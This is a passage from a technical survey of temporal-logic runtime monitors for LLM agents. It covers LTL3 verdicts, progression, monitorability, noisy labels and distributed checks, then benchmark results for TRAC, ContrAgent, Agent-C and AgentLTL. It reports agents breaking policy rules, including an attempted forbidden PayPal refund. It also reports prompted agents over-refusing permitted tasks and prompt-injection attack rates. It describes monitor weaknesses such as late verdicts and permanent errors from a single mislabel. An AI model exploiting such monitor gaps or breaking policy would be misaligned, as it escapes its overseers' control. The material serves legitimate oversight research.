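2. If the tool may replace N p with p and N q with q anywhere, G p must have the same value as G N p, and G q the same value as G N q.
3. So G p and G q are both true, and the agent will stay logged in forever and the database will stay online forever, merely because both are so at deployment.

All-times validity avoids this problem, because the temporal version of necessitation holds for it.

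All-times validity can also be stricter than a tool needs. Williamson defines a stronger form of real-world validity, under which a formula counts as valid only if replacing it with "true" inside any larger formula always gives a real-world equivalent. Given a few basic assumptions, this is the weakest strengthening that makes equivalents interchangeable. What it requires for agents depends on which operators the tool supports. Take the formula

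F p → N F p

which means "if p happens now or later, then at deployment p was happening or still to come". It is true at d and at every later position, because anything that happens from a later position onwards also happens after d. It can be false before d, when p happens only during testing.

If the tool evaluates its formulas at d and supports only future operators and N, it never evaluates any subformula at a position before d. It can therefore safely replace F p → N F p with *true*, even inside G, although the formula isn't valid at all times. Adding past operators to the tool makes the replacement unsafe. For example, if an agent did p only during testing, H(F p → N F p) is false at d, but the tool would simplify it to H *true*, which every agent satisfies.

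## Reaching a verdict from an unfinished trace

The truth of a formula can depend on the whole trace, but a monitor has only the part recorded so far. For example, at the deployment moment of the refund trace, nobody can know whether F *refund* is true, because that depends on what the agent does later. The monitor needs a way to report that a formula is still undecided, and some requirements stay undecided as long as the agent runs.

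### Three verdicts and four

The usual solution is a three-valued version of LTL called LTL₃, which Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study in detail. For a given record, the verdict on a formula is:

- satisfied, if the formula is true however the trace continues
- violated, if the formula is false however the trace continues
- open, in all other cases

The first two verdicts are final. Amjad and colleagues treat "open" as the absence of a verdict rather than a third truth value. One sign of this is that a monitor can't work out the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. Before the agent has done anything, F *refund* and F ¬*refund* are both open, but F *refund* ∨ F ¬*refund* is already satisfied, because the next position either has a refund or doesn't. F *refund* ∨ F *approval* also joins two open formulas, but it is open.

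The four-valued version splits "open" in two by asking what the result would be if the session ended here. These are the verdicts on four formulas when a monitor starts at position 2 of the refund trace, the deployment moment:

| Formula | After position 2 (no approval or refund) | After position 3 (refund) |
|---|---|---|
| ¬*refund* W *approval* | open, satisfied if the session ended here | violated |
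| ¬*refund* U *approval* | open, violated if the session ended here | violated |
| F *refund* | open, violated if the session ended here | satisfied |
| G ¬*refund* | open, satisfied if the session ended here | violated |

The provisional verdicts can change any number of times. If the company requires a confirmation after every refund, the provisional verdict becomes "violated" with each refund and returns to "satisfied" with each confirmation.

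LTL₃ assumes that another step will always come. In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues instead define the four verdicts over finite continuations, including the empty one, because sessions end. For example, the formula X *true* means "there is a next position". It is satisfied from the start in LTL₃, but in ContrAgent it stays open until the second step.

### Formula progression

One way to compute verdicts is progression. After each position, the monitor replaces the formula with a new one that describes what the rest of the trace must satisfy. In these rules, from Alamdari and colleagues, φ′ stands for the result of applying the rules to φ at the current position:

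| Formula | Replacement |
|---|---|
| p | *true* if p is true at this position, otherwise *false* |
| ¬φ | ¬φ′ |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ′ ∧ ψ′ |
| X φ | φ |
| F φ | φ′ ∨ F φ |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

W follows the same rule as U. The old formula is true at position i exactly when the new one is true at i + 1. The verdict is "satisfied" if the new formula simplifies to *true* and "violated" if it simplifies to *false*.

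Take "no refund until there is an approval", ¬*refund* W *approval*. A monitor that starts at position 0 of the refund trace finds an approval there, so the replacement is *true* ∨ (…), which is *true*. The verdict is "satisfied" at once, and nothing later can change it. A monitor that starts at d = 2 gets a different result:

| Position | Labels | Replacement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no approval, no refund | *false* ∨ (*true* ∧ (¬*refund* W *approval*)) | open |
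| 3 | refund, no approval | *false* ∨ (*false* ∧ (¬*refund* W *approval*)) | violated |

At position 2, the replacement simplifies to the original formula, so the requirement on the agent is unchanged. At position 3, it simplifies to *false*, so the approval at position 4 cannot change the verdict.

The remaining formula also shows what the agent still has to do. After an approval, F(*approval* ∧ X F *refund*) becomes F *refund* ∨ F(*approval* ∧ X F *refund*). This is equivalent to F *refund*, because the second half can't be true unless the first is. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression to automata partly because people can read the remaining formula, and partly because a company can add or remove rules without building a new automaton.

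The method depends on how well the monitor simplifies. Amjad and colleagues prove that progression gives exactly the LTL₃ verdicts if the monitor recognises every formula that is always true and every formula that is always false. A complete test of this kind can be slow, so practical monitors use simpler rules and may report a verdict late. Suppose one department requires a log entry at some point after each refund, and another forbids log entries after a refund:

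G(*refund* → X F *log*) ∧ G(*refund* → X G ¬*log*)

The first refund makes a violation certain, because the remaining formula then includes F *log* ∧ G ¬*log*, which can't be true. Progression reproduces both parts unchanged at each step without a log entry, so a monitor that doesn't check for the contradiction will report nothing until someone writes to the log. Testing beforehand whether the two rules can both be true wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a session with no refunds satisfies both.

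Alamdari and colleagues cite the view that such cases are rare in real specifications. These cases matter most when the monitor is supposed to block calls, because a refund, for example, will already have gone through by the time the monitor reports the violation.

*Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can find violations of some safety formulas without progression or an automaton, by evaluating the formula directly on the record so far. This takes time proportional to the length of the record times the length of the formula. The method works if every record that makes a violation certain also contains enough information to show it. On finite traces, this is true of every formula of the form G α in which α has only past operators, such as G(*refund* → O *approval*).

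### Requirements that never get a verdict

For some formulas, one or both of the final verdicts are impossible while the agent is running:

| Formula | Can become "satisfied" | Can become "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬*refund* | no | yes, at the first refund |
| F *confirmation* | yes, at the first confirmation | no |
| ¬*refund* U *approval* | yes, at an approval with no earlier refund | yes, at a refund with no approval by then |
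| G(*refund* → F *confirmation*) | no | no |
| G F *backup* | no | no |

Any violation of a safety property such as G ¬*refund* shows up after finitely many steps. A monitor can't refute "every refund is eventually confirmed" while the session runs, because a missing confirmation might still come. It can't establish the property either, because the agent might issue another refund and never confirm it. G F *backup* also stays open, because any finite trace could be followed by endless backups or by none.

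A property is monitorable if watching a running system can settle whether it holds, but researchers disagree about how often this must be possible. Amjad and colleagues arrange the main definitions in a hierarchy. The weakest requires only that some record leads to a final verdict. X *signoff* ∨ G F *backup* meets this definition because a sign-off at the second position satisfies the formula. Without that sign-off, only G F *backup* remains, and no verdict is possible. Amjad and colleagues use an existing term, "ugly prefix", for a record that rules out any later verdict. A company could switch the monitor off when it reaches one.

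A stricter definition allows no ugly prefixes. The formula ¬*refund* U *approval* meets it because a verdict always remains possible, but a monitor will never reach one if the agent never issues a refund or gets an approval. The strictest definition requires a verdict on every trace after finitely many steps, which "no refund in the first ten steps" satisfies.

Deadlines make many more requirements checkable. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give a simple test for metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time intervals to the operators of LTL. It works as follows:

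1. Write the formula using only U, "and" and "not". F φ becomes *true* U φ, and G φ becomes ¬(*true* U ¬φ).
2. For each U without a time limit, count the negations it stands inside.
3. If all the counts are even, a monitor can detect every satisfaction of the formula. If they are all odd, it can detect every violation.

The confirmation rule becomes

¬(*true* U (*refund* ∧ ¬(*true* U *confirmation*)))

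The outer U is inside one negation and the inner U is inside two, so the test gives no guarantee. If each confirmation must come within 60 seconds, the inner U has a time limit and the test no longer applies to it. Only the outer U remains, and it is inside an odd number of negations, so a monitor can detect every violation. The same is true of G F[0,24] *backup*, which requires that the next backup is never more than a day away.

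The monitor also needs its own clock. If it runs only when the agent calls a tool, it won't detect a missed deadline until the next call, and an agent that has stopped working may never make one.

### When the session ends

Once a session is over, every LTLf formula is either true or false of its log. Xiao and colleagues prove a result about when a check during the session finds the same violations as a check of the complete log. In ContrAgent, a contract fails during a session if its guarantee is permanently violated and its assumption is not. It fails at the end if the assumption is true of the complete trace and the guarantee is false.

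Their Proposition 1 states that if the assumption is true of the complete trace and the guarantee is a safety property, the contract fails at the end exactly when it failed at some point during the session. This holds because any trace that violates a safety property has a prefix that already makes the violation certain. Conversely, if the violation was certain at some point, every continuation from there violates the guarantee, including the complete trace.

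The two checks can disagree if either condition is missing. The confirmation rule isn't a safety property, so a missing confirmation counts as a failure only at the end. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent of any outstanding duties when the session ends.

In ContrAgent, the rule G(*refund* → X *log*), "log each refund in the next step", is not a safety property, although it looks like one. A session that ends on a refund violates the rule, but the violation isn't certain until the session ends, because a log entry could still follow.

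A contract's verdict can change if its assumption is broken later. Suppose a contract assumes that a policy service always supplies valid data. The agent exceeds its refund limit at step 5, and the service first supplies invalid data at step 8. The contract counts as failed at step 5 but not at the end, because the assumption turned out to be false. Someone who reads only the final result would miss that the agent broke its limit while the data were still valid.

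The proposition is about exact verdicts. If progression reports a violation late, checking during the session can miss a failure that checking the complete log finds.

### After the first violation

A final verdict can't change, so a monitor that evaluates a rule from position 0 reports nothing new after the first violation. If the rule is G ¬*refund*, the verdict is the same after one refund as after a hundred. ContrAgent avoids this when it blocks calls, because it removes each rejected call from the monitored trace. A monitor that only observes the agent needs another way to report later violations.

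*Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose speed must stay below 10 from time 0 to 100. The vehicle exceeds the limit from time 20 to 35, with its highest speed at 30, and again from 40 to 45. A classic monitor reports the highest robustness that the complete signal could still reach. This number becomes negative at time 20, falls to −5 at time 30 and stays there, because robustness for "always" is the smallest value over the whole period.

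A monitor can instead reset after a violation, or report whether the current moment is a cause of the violation. Zhang and colleagues call the second approach causation monitoring. Their quantitative version also reports how far the current moment is from being a cause.

| Event | Classic monitor | Resetting monitor | Quantitative causation monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| first violation begins (20) | reported | reported | reported |
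| speed begins to fall (30) | not reported | not reported | reported |
| first violation ends (35) | not reported | reported | reported |
| second violation begins (40) | not reported | reported | reported |

The classic verdicts can be calculated from the output of the causation monitors, which took little extra time in the experiments.

For language-model agents, Alamdari and colleagues use resets. Their checker, TRAC, has a variant that returns to the original formula after each final verdict, whether "satisfied" or "violated". It can therefore count violations, and one wrong label doesn't fix the verdict forever. But resetting can change what a rule means, as the formula ¬*refund* W *approval* shows on the refund trace:

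| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | approval | nothing | deployment | refund | approval | refund |
| Without resets | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| With resets | satisfied | open | open | violated | satisfied | violated |

The approval at position 4 satisfies the formula, so the monitor resets and has no record of the approval when the refund comes at position 5. With resets, this formula accepts a refund only if an approval comes in the same step.

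The author can avoid the problem by moving the memory into the labels. TRAC's labelling function may use the whole history, so it can supply a statement *approved_so_far*. The rule then becomes G(*refund* → *approved_so_far*). With resets, this version reports no violations on the refund trace. If the approval at position 0 were missing, it would report only the refund at position 3.

Resets also affect rules that share a formula. Suppose a company joins "never use the override code" and "confirm every refund" with "and" in one formula. If the agent uses the code while a refund is waiting for confirmation, the reset deletes the duty to confirm that refund. TRAC can avoid this by tracking each rule separately.

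### Wrong and uncertain labels

A monitor that follows all these rules can still reach the wrong verdict if its record of events is wrong. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) mention a Mars mission whose messages sometimes arrive out of order and drones whose lost data lead to false readings. They present a logic called EDMon for comparing answers to the questions of which requirements are immune to a given kind of noise and when an operator can trust a monitor that works from a noisy record.

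EDMon covers four kinds of noise. They can affect the refund rule G(*refund* → O *approval*) as follows:

| Noise | Effect on the record | Possible false alarm | Possible missed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| stutter | repeats a position | none | none |
| loss | deletes a position | the approval disappears | an unapproved refund disappears |
| out of order | swaps two neighbouring positions | a refund moves ahead of its approval | a late approval moves ahead of the refund |
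| corruption | replaces the labels at a position | an approval gets another label | a question gets the label "approval" |

A limit of one refund per order is sensitive to stutter, because a repeated entry looks like a second refund. F *backup* is unaffected by swapped entries, because it requires only that the backup happen at some point.

A final verdict can make the effect of a single wrong label permanent. If the labelling function mislabels a question as an approval, ¬*refund* W *approval* counts as satisfied, and the monitor will accept every later refund. If the function has a 1% chance of making this mistake at each step, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false approval within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company could reduce this risk by accepting approvals only through a tool call that the supervisor makes, instead of inferring them from message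 text.

Where labels require judgement, the monitor can keep track of how uncertain they are. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace "true" and "false" with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations for a statement and s against it, and the usual setting for a yes-or-no question, they are:

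- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Suppose six observations indicate that an account is frozen and two indicate that it isn't. Belief is then 0.6, and disbelief and uncertainty are both 0.2. If the company requires a belief of at least 0.7 for a verdict, it can't reach one yet. Six more observations that the account is frozen would raise belief to 0.75. This calculation assumes that the observations are independent, which they wouldn't be if they came from asking the same language model about the same message 14 times. Herd and colleagues let the author choose how to combine evidence, and averaging is one option when the evidence isn't independent.

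The approach suits lasting facts, such as whether an account is frozen, better than rules that a single event can break. If the monitor adds up evidence this way, ten steps that comply with a rule and one that breaks it give a belief of 0.77 and a disbelief of 0.08, even though a single violation makes "always" false. The language also has no "until" operator (U) yet, so it can't express "no refund until there is an approval" in that form.

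### Parallel agents have no shared present

Agents that work in parallel and exchange messages each produce their own sequence of positions. An event of one agent definitely comes before an event of another only if a message or chain of messages leads from the first to the second. If no chain connects them in either direction, their order is undefined, so the agents have no shared present moment.

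*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a team of agents that reviews software changes. An agent called TestRunner tests a change, and another called Committer decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and TestRunner's report of this reaches Committer. TestRunner then finds a failure, but its second report is still on its way when Committer decides. A monitor that read a single log sorted by sending time would block the merge, but Committer has only the first report and goes ahead.

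Causal Past Logic, which Bollig published in May 2026, evaluates rules from the point of view of the agent that has to decide. Its main operator is @A φ, "φ is true at the latest event of agent A that is visible from here". An event is visible if it is the agent's own current or earlier event or if a chain of messages leads from it to the current event. The condition for a merge includes

@*TestRunner*((¬*failed* ∧ ¬*pending*) S *passed*)

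or "at TestRunner's latest visible event, the tests have passed, and since then they have neither failed nor started again". This is true when Committer decides. A separate condition checks that the result is for the version that Committer is about to merge.

The logic has only past operators, so an agent can always evaluate a rule to true or false, though the next message can change the result. The merge was unsafe even though the verdict was correct, because the tests had in fact failed. A company that can't accept that risk has to change the procedure, for example by having Committer wait until TestRunner reports that all its tests are finished.

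Specification writers have to be careful where they put "not", because @A φ is false whenever no event of A is visible, whatever φ is. Suppose a refund agent has never received a message from its supervisor. Then ¬@*Supervisor*(*revoked*) is true, and a rule that relies on it would let the agent issue refunds. A rule that relies on @*Supervisor*(¬*revoked*) would stop the agent, because that formula is false in the same situation.

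The position of S matters too. Bollig had a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra write a similar rule three times. In one run, it put S outside the @ operator, so the rule checked the deciding agent's own history instead of the other agent's. The coding agent found the mistake through its own tests and corrected it.

To evaluate these rules, each agent counts how many of every other agent's events are visible to it and stores the truth values of the relevant formulas at the latest of those events. Every message carries a copy of this information. The receiver compares the counts and adopts the sender's entries wherever they are newer, so a message that arrives out of order can't overwrite newer entries with old ones. Bollig proved that each agent computes the formula's true value at its current event, and the core argument of the proof was checked by computer. Merging took less than 0.1 milliseconds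 per event, and the copied information added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, the added data grew from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes as the number of agents rose from 2 to 32.

Each agent in such a team also has its own deployment event. If no chain of messages connects a supervisor agent's approval of a refund with the refund agent's deployment, the approval comes neither before nor after the deployment, and a rule that counts only approvals since deployment has no definite answer. The company can settle the order by having the refund agent announce its deployment to the supervisor and counting only approvals the supervisor gives after receiving the announcement.

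## Measured results with language-model agents

Several recent studies compare checking an agent's behavior against temporal logic formulas with asking a second language model whether the agent followed the rules. The formulas usually do better, but it is hard to say by how much because some tests measure success with the same formulas that the checker uses.

### Finding violations in finished logs

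Alamdari and colleagues had language-model agents deliver 20 packages by truck, cook a meal, and take a measurement with a thermometer, all in simulated text environments. The agents knew the rules (27 for the truck, four for cooking and five for the measurement) but sometimes broke them. The researchers then tried several ways of finding the violations in the logs:

- A model reads the rules and the whole log and lists the violations, with or without worked examples.
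- A model gets the rules, the examples and the log, plus a correct list of the basic statements that are true at each step.
- A model only labels the steps, and their checker, TRAC, evaluates the formulas on those labels.

In a comparison over 40 runs, TRAC had the highest F1 score in all three environments. An F1 score of 1 means that a method found every violation and raised no false alarms. Even with small models labelling the steps, TRAC scored higher than the largest models judging alone. Giving the judging models correct labels did not reliably help, which suggests that order and timing caused more of their errors than recognising events did.

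However, the reference answers in this test came from TRAC itself, running on perfect labels. The test therefore can't detect a badly written formula, because the same formula produces the reference answers. It also can't detect a problem with resets, because both versions use them. As the refund trace showed, a rule with "until" can change its meaning when the monitor resets after each verdict, so the test could mark a judge wrong for correctly applying the rule as written.

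The labels were less reliable than the F1 results might suggest. In the cooking and measurement tasks, most models labelled 98% or 99% of statements correctly, but in the truck task every model got between 77% and 79% right. The smallest model did about as well on the truck task as the largest, so the errors probably don't come from a lack of ability. They may arise because the labeller had to judge each action from its text, while the correct labels came from the state of the simulation.

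A second experiment tested the judges on artificial logs in which each step mentions an animal, a shape, a colour and a number. The model had to say whether the log satisfied a formula such as F(A ∧ X F B), "A happens, and B happens at some later step". Half the logs did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Smaller models began to fail when A and B were about ten steps apart, and at larger distances they did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled this formula well even at 1,000 steps, but their accuracy fell with distance when the formula had 16 alternative sequences of events. Accuracy also fell when the models had to check more rules at once or each step contained more details. Stating the rule more precisely, or adding the LTL formula, didn't reliably help.

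The logs grew longer as the events moved apart, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of log length. The models also had no tools, and the strongest ones tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are far behind current models. A current agent might write a short program to check the log instead of reading it. Alamdari and colleagues list such programs as future work.

A more independent test uses R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 agent records already labeled "safe" or "unsafe". On these records, ContrAgent, the contract checker by Xiao and colleagues, reached an F1 score of 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. The contracts came from the benchmark's list of risk types, which may have made the task easier. AgentAuditor did better than ContrAgent by using a language model as the judge and giving it a memory of earlier cases. So a model judge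 with such a memory can outperform a set of formulas, at least when many of the risks depend on what a text means.

### Right results by the wrong procedure

The benchmark τ²-bench simulates customer service and gives an agent credit if the database ends up in the correct state, without checking the steps the agent took. Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts for 37 rules from the benchmark's policy documents and applied them to 4,464 recorded runs. In the table, the first number is the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts. The second is the share that it completed correctly in all four attempts without breaking a rule in any of them.

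| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6% → 0% | 36.0% → 0% | 25.4% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% → 46.5% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 19.3% → 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6% → 13.2% | 26.0% → 14.0% | 17.5% → 2.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.6% → 41.2% | 38.0% → 30.0% | 26.3% → 12.3% |

The zeros for Claude 3.7 come mostly from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. Without this rule, its results are 59%, 26% and 19%, so almost all of the gap in retail disappears. Other violations look more serious. In 46% of its successful telecom runs, for example, o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage. The combined score counts both kinds of violation equally, so it measures how often agents depart from a policy but not the resulting harm.

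Elkoussy and Perez found a similar gap when they asked models where certain functions and classes were defined in 16 public Python projects. An answer counted as grounded only if every name in it had appeared in a file that the agent opened. Qwen3.5-397B answered about half of the questions correctly, but none of its answers was grounded under the default prompt. It may have remembered the projects from its training. The check is only a rough measure of support. It agreed with a model judge on 78% of the runs, which is little better than chance because few answers counted as grounded under either method.

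### Blocking calls before they run

A checker that runs during a session can stop violations, but it can also stop the agent from finishing its task. Xiao and colleagues measured both effects on SOPBench, which covers seven customer service domains, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks per domain. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that didn't go through.

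| Method | Success | Safety | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% | none |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Safety rose from 32% to 98%, but the agent in the first row had never seen the policy. It is fairer to compare ContrAgent with an agent that had the policy in its prompt, and the main gain is then in success. The prompted agent often refused tasks that the policy allowed, especially when the policy was long. With ten or more constraints, it completed only 18% of the permitted tasks, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them. For tasks with one or two constraints, however, ContrAgent lowered success from 93% to 78%, a drop that is not visible in the overall average.

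Separate checks also helped with a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its safety was only 45% with the policy in the prompt but still 98% under ContrAgent, because the checks don't depend on how well the agent follows instructions. Success fell to 68%, since it still depends on the agent's ability to follow instructions.

The same contracts did less well on recorded SOPBench runs. They caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models, and only 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model from the live test. The false-alarm rate on safe runs was below 1% for 19 of the models. Correcting the most important label would have raised the catch rate by only 0.3 percentage points, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts. The 98% in the live test may therefore depend heavily on which tasks it included. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, and two of the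 three authors are affiliated with that company, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

Xiao and colleagues also tested contracts against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email. Their contracts treat a value as untrusted if it came from a tool result and the user never mentioned it. On recorded runs of 22 models, blocking suspicious calls with such values would have reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. But the contracts used the benchmark's reference solution for each task to identify legitimate recipients, and a company wouldn't have that solution for a new request. A second version reached 1.7%, but it had learned its contracts from the same attacks. No check on tool calls could have stopped most of the attacks that got past the first version, because they involved no malicious tool call.

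### Enforcing rules while the model writes

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C that intervenes even earlier. It handles a proposed tool call as follows:

1. The model writes the name of the tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the call to the trace and asks a solver, a program that tests whether a logical formula can be true, whether the session could still satisfy all the rules.
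4. If so, the call runs. If not, Agent-C deletes the call and has the model write another.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the output and continue from there. Providers of closed models don't give access to all the token probabilities this requires, so Agent-C prompts those models again from the beginning.

The lookup in the second step lets Agent-C check refunds against payments that aren't in the session's trace. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt but still attempted the PayPal refund. Agent-C compared the proposed account with the recorded payment method and stopped the call.

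The main tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Conformance measures how well the agent followed the policy, and utility counts the tasks it completed while complying.

| Model | Conformance without → with Agent-C | Utility without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

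Open-weight models averaged 38% conformance without protection, 74% with DynaGuard (which uses a language model as the judge), and 82% with AgentSpec (which uses hand-written rules). With Agent-C, they also reached 100%.

Agent-C's design should produce a result of 100%, because Kamath and colleagues prove that every call it lets through leaves the session able to satisfy the rules. The figure therefore mainly confirms that the software works as intended, and doesn't show that the formulas capture the written policy. Tests with 34 hostile tasks are more informative on this point, because the researchers listed each task's harmful actions by hand. Agent-C allowed none of these actions, while unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in more than 20% of the retail tasks. The rise in utility is also less surprising given that tasks completed in violation of the policy don't count towards it.

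Agent-C doesn't guarantee that an agent will later take an action that a rule requires. If the rule is "after opening a file, close it", Agent-C can't force the model to close the file. A session that stops too early ends in an error state, and the proof of compliance covers only complete sessions that end normally.

### When blocking makes answers worse

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on twelve kinds of workflow with loops, branches and lists. The tools did simple arithmetic under names such as "tool_a", so the models couldn't guess the answers from general knowledge. AgentLTL calculated a compliance score, the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied, where 1 is perfect. In the "block and warn" setting, AgentLTL stopped a call that broke a rule but let it through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. Each model completed 360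 runs per setting.

| Model | Compliance without → with blocking | Correct answers without → with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 → 0.72 | 32.5% → 30.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 → 0.96 | 50.8% → 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 → 0.83 | 43.3% → 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 → 0.87 | 55.6% → 78.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 → 0.90 | 98.9% → 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 → 0.82 | 94.4% → 71.1% |
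| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 82.8% → 76.7% |

Compliance rose for five of the seven models, but the share of correct answers fell for five. The paper reports an average gain of about two percentage points in correct answers, entirely from large gains by two models. A harsher setting, which ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, gave the lowest share of correct answers for five models.

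Part of this loss may come from how the rules were generated. For each task, a program carried out the procedure once and generated rules from that reference run, including rules about the order of the calls. When no calls were blocked, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually got the right answer, although it satisfied only 15% of the rules about the overall order. Some of its departures from the reference run therefore did not prevent a right answer, and blocking them may have disrupted a method that worked. In a clinic or a bank, the order could matter even when the answer is right. A company that generates rules from examples of good behaviour has to decide which features of those examples are required.

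### Acting on a predicted violation

Blocking can come too late for some rules. In Alamdari and colleagues' tests, one cooking rule allows the agent to take the knife only if it will cut something within the next four steps. A violation becomes certain only four steps after the agent has taken the knife.

A variant of TRAC therefore estimates the chance of a violation within the next three steps. At each step it has the model generate several possible continuations, labels them and evaluates the formulas. If 6 out of 20 continuations contained an unapproved refund, the estimated risk would be 30%. When the risk exceeds a threshold, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways:

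- It adds a warning to the prompt that states what the remaining formula requires.
- It samples five outputs and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It takes the next action from a second copy of the model that has instructions to follow the rules but no task to complete.

Over 40 runs for each method, every combination of model and environment had fewer violations with at least one of these interventions, and the agents' task rewards didn't fall significantly. But no single intervention was best in every combination, so a company would have to test them on its own agent. Alamdari and colleagues chose models that were likely to break rules fairly often, which leaves more room for improvement than a stronger model would.

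The predictions don't account for future input from the environment, because the continuations contain only the agent's outputs. If the refund agent asks for approval and the supervisor says no, the prediction can't reflect the refusal until it arrives.

According to Xiao and colleagues, ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) predicts risk using a learned model of the agent instead of fresh samples, and intervenes when the risk reaches a threshold. The model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that in past sessions, whenever a refund agent had no approval, its next step was a refund 20% of the time, an approval 50% of the time and something else 30% of the time. If r is the chance that a refund comes before any approval, then r = 0.2 + 0.3r, which gives r ≈ 0.29. The calculation takes almost no computing at run time,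 but the probabilities describe the agent that produced the past sessions, so they may be wrong after an update to the agent's language model or prompt.

### Using the score as a reward

The AgentLTL score can also serve as a reward for training. Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 short tasks. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from answering correctly, and a quarter from similarity to the reference run.

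| Test | Compliance before → after | Correct answers before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows not in the training set | 0.63 → 0.80 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
| Familiar workflows, new tool names | 0.65 → 0.77 | 23.1% → 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 0.56 → 0.78 | 13.4% → 57.2% |

The average number of tool calls on the full benchmark fell from 50 to 9, because the original model often repeated calls without making progress. The model also improved when the tools had new names, which suggests that it learned something about procedures rather than memorising which tool follows which.

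It is unclear how much of this is due to the temporal rules, because the other half of the reward also favoured correct runs and the experiment doesn't include a model trained on that half alone. The paper's strongest evidence of transfer is a gain from 4 to 14 correct answers in 30 runs on tasks that shared neither tools nor structure with the training tasks, but those runs covered only one kind of workflow. On workflows that combined nested loops with branches, the trained model still got every answer wrong. Training and testing also relied on the same kind of rules, so a flaw in how the program generates them would affect both.

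### Who writes the rules, and where checking starts

The four systems with published formulas differ in ways that limit any comparison of their scores:

| | TRAC | ContrAgent | AgentLTL | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the formulas | researchers, or a program that converts existing planning rules | a language model, with human review | a program, from a reference run | researchers, from policy documents |
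| What the checker can observe | text in and out, through a labeller | messages, tool calls and results, counters | tool calls, arguments and results | tool calls, results and the tools' stored data |
| Response to a violation | reports it, or intervenes on a prediction | blocks the call, or reports it afterwards | blocks with a warning, or lowers the score | has the model write another call |
| Where evaluation starts | start of the run, or the latest reset | start of the session | start of the run | whole trace |

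In most of these tests, people who knew the benchmark prepared or reviewed the rules. None of the studies measures how often an ordinary compliance department would write a wrong formula, or how serious the consequences would be. Kamath and colleagues report that strong language models can translate policies into Agent-C's language, which makes rules easier to write, but someone still has to check the translation.

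The last row of the table shows that all four systems start with an empty trace, so deployment is in effect at position 0. Since nothing comes before deployment, a rule gives the same verdict whether or not it discards earlier events. The tests therefore can't show which choice works better, or how often a company would choose the wrong one.

None of the four languages has an operator for "now", meaning the moment of deployment, and none of the experiments described here appears to use a rule that needs one. Some of the systems could support a rule such as "the agent never holds payment access unless it holds it now" with extra work. ContrAgent can store a fact at the start of a session and compare later calls with it. Agent-C can read the tools' stored data, but only at the time of each call, so "now" would refer to the time of that call rather than to deployment.

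Agent-C's access to stored data also means that someone writing a rule can unknowingly decide whether old approvals count. For example, "no refund without an approval" could be written as a rule that a call to the approval tool must come before the refund, or as a rule that the database must mark the order as approved. If a supervisor approved the refund yesterday and the agent's session starts today, Agent-C blocks the refund under the first rule, because yesterday's call isn't in the trace, but allows it under the second.

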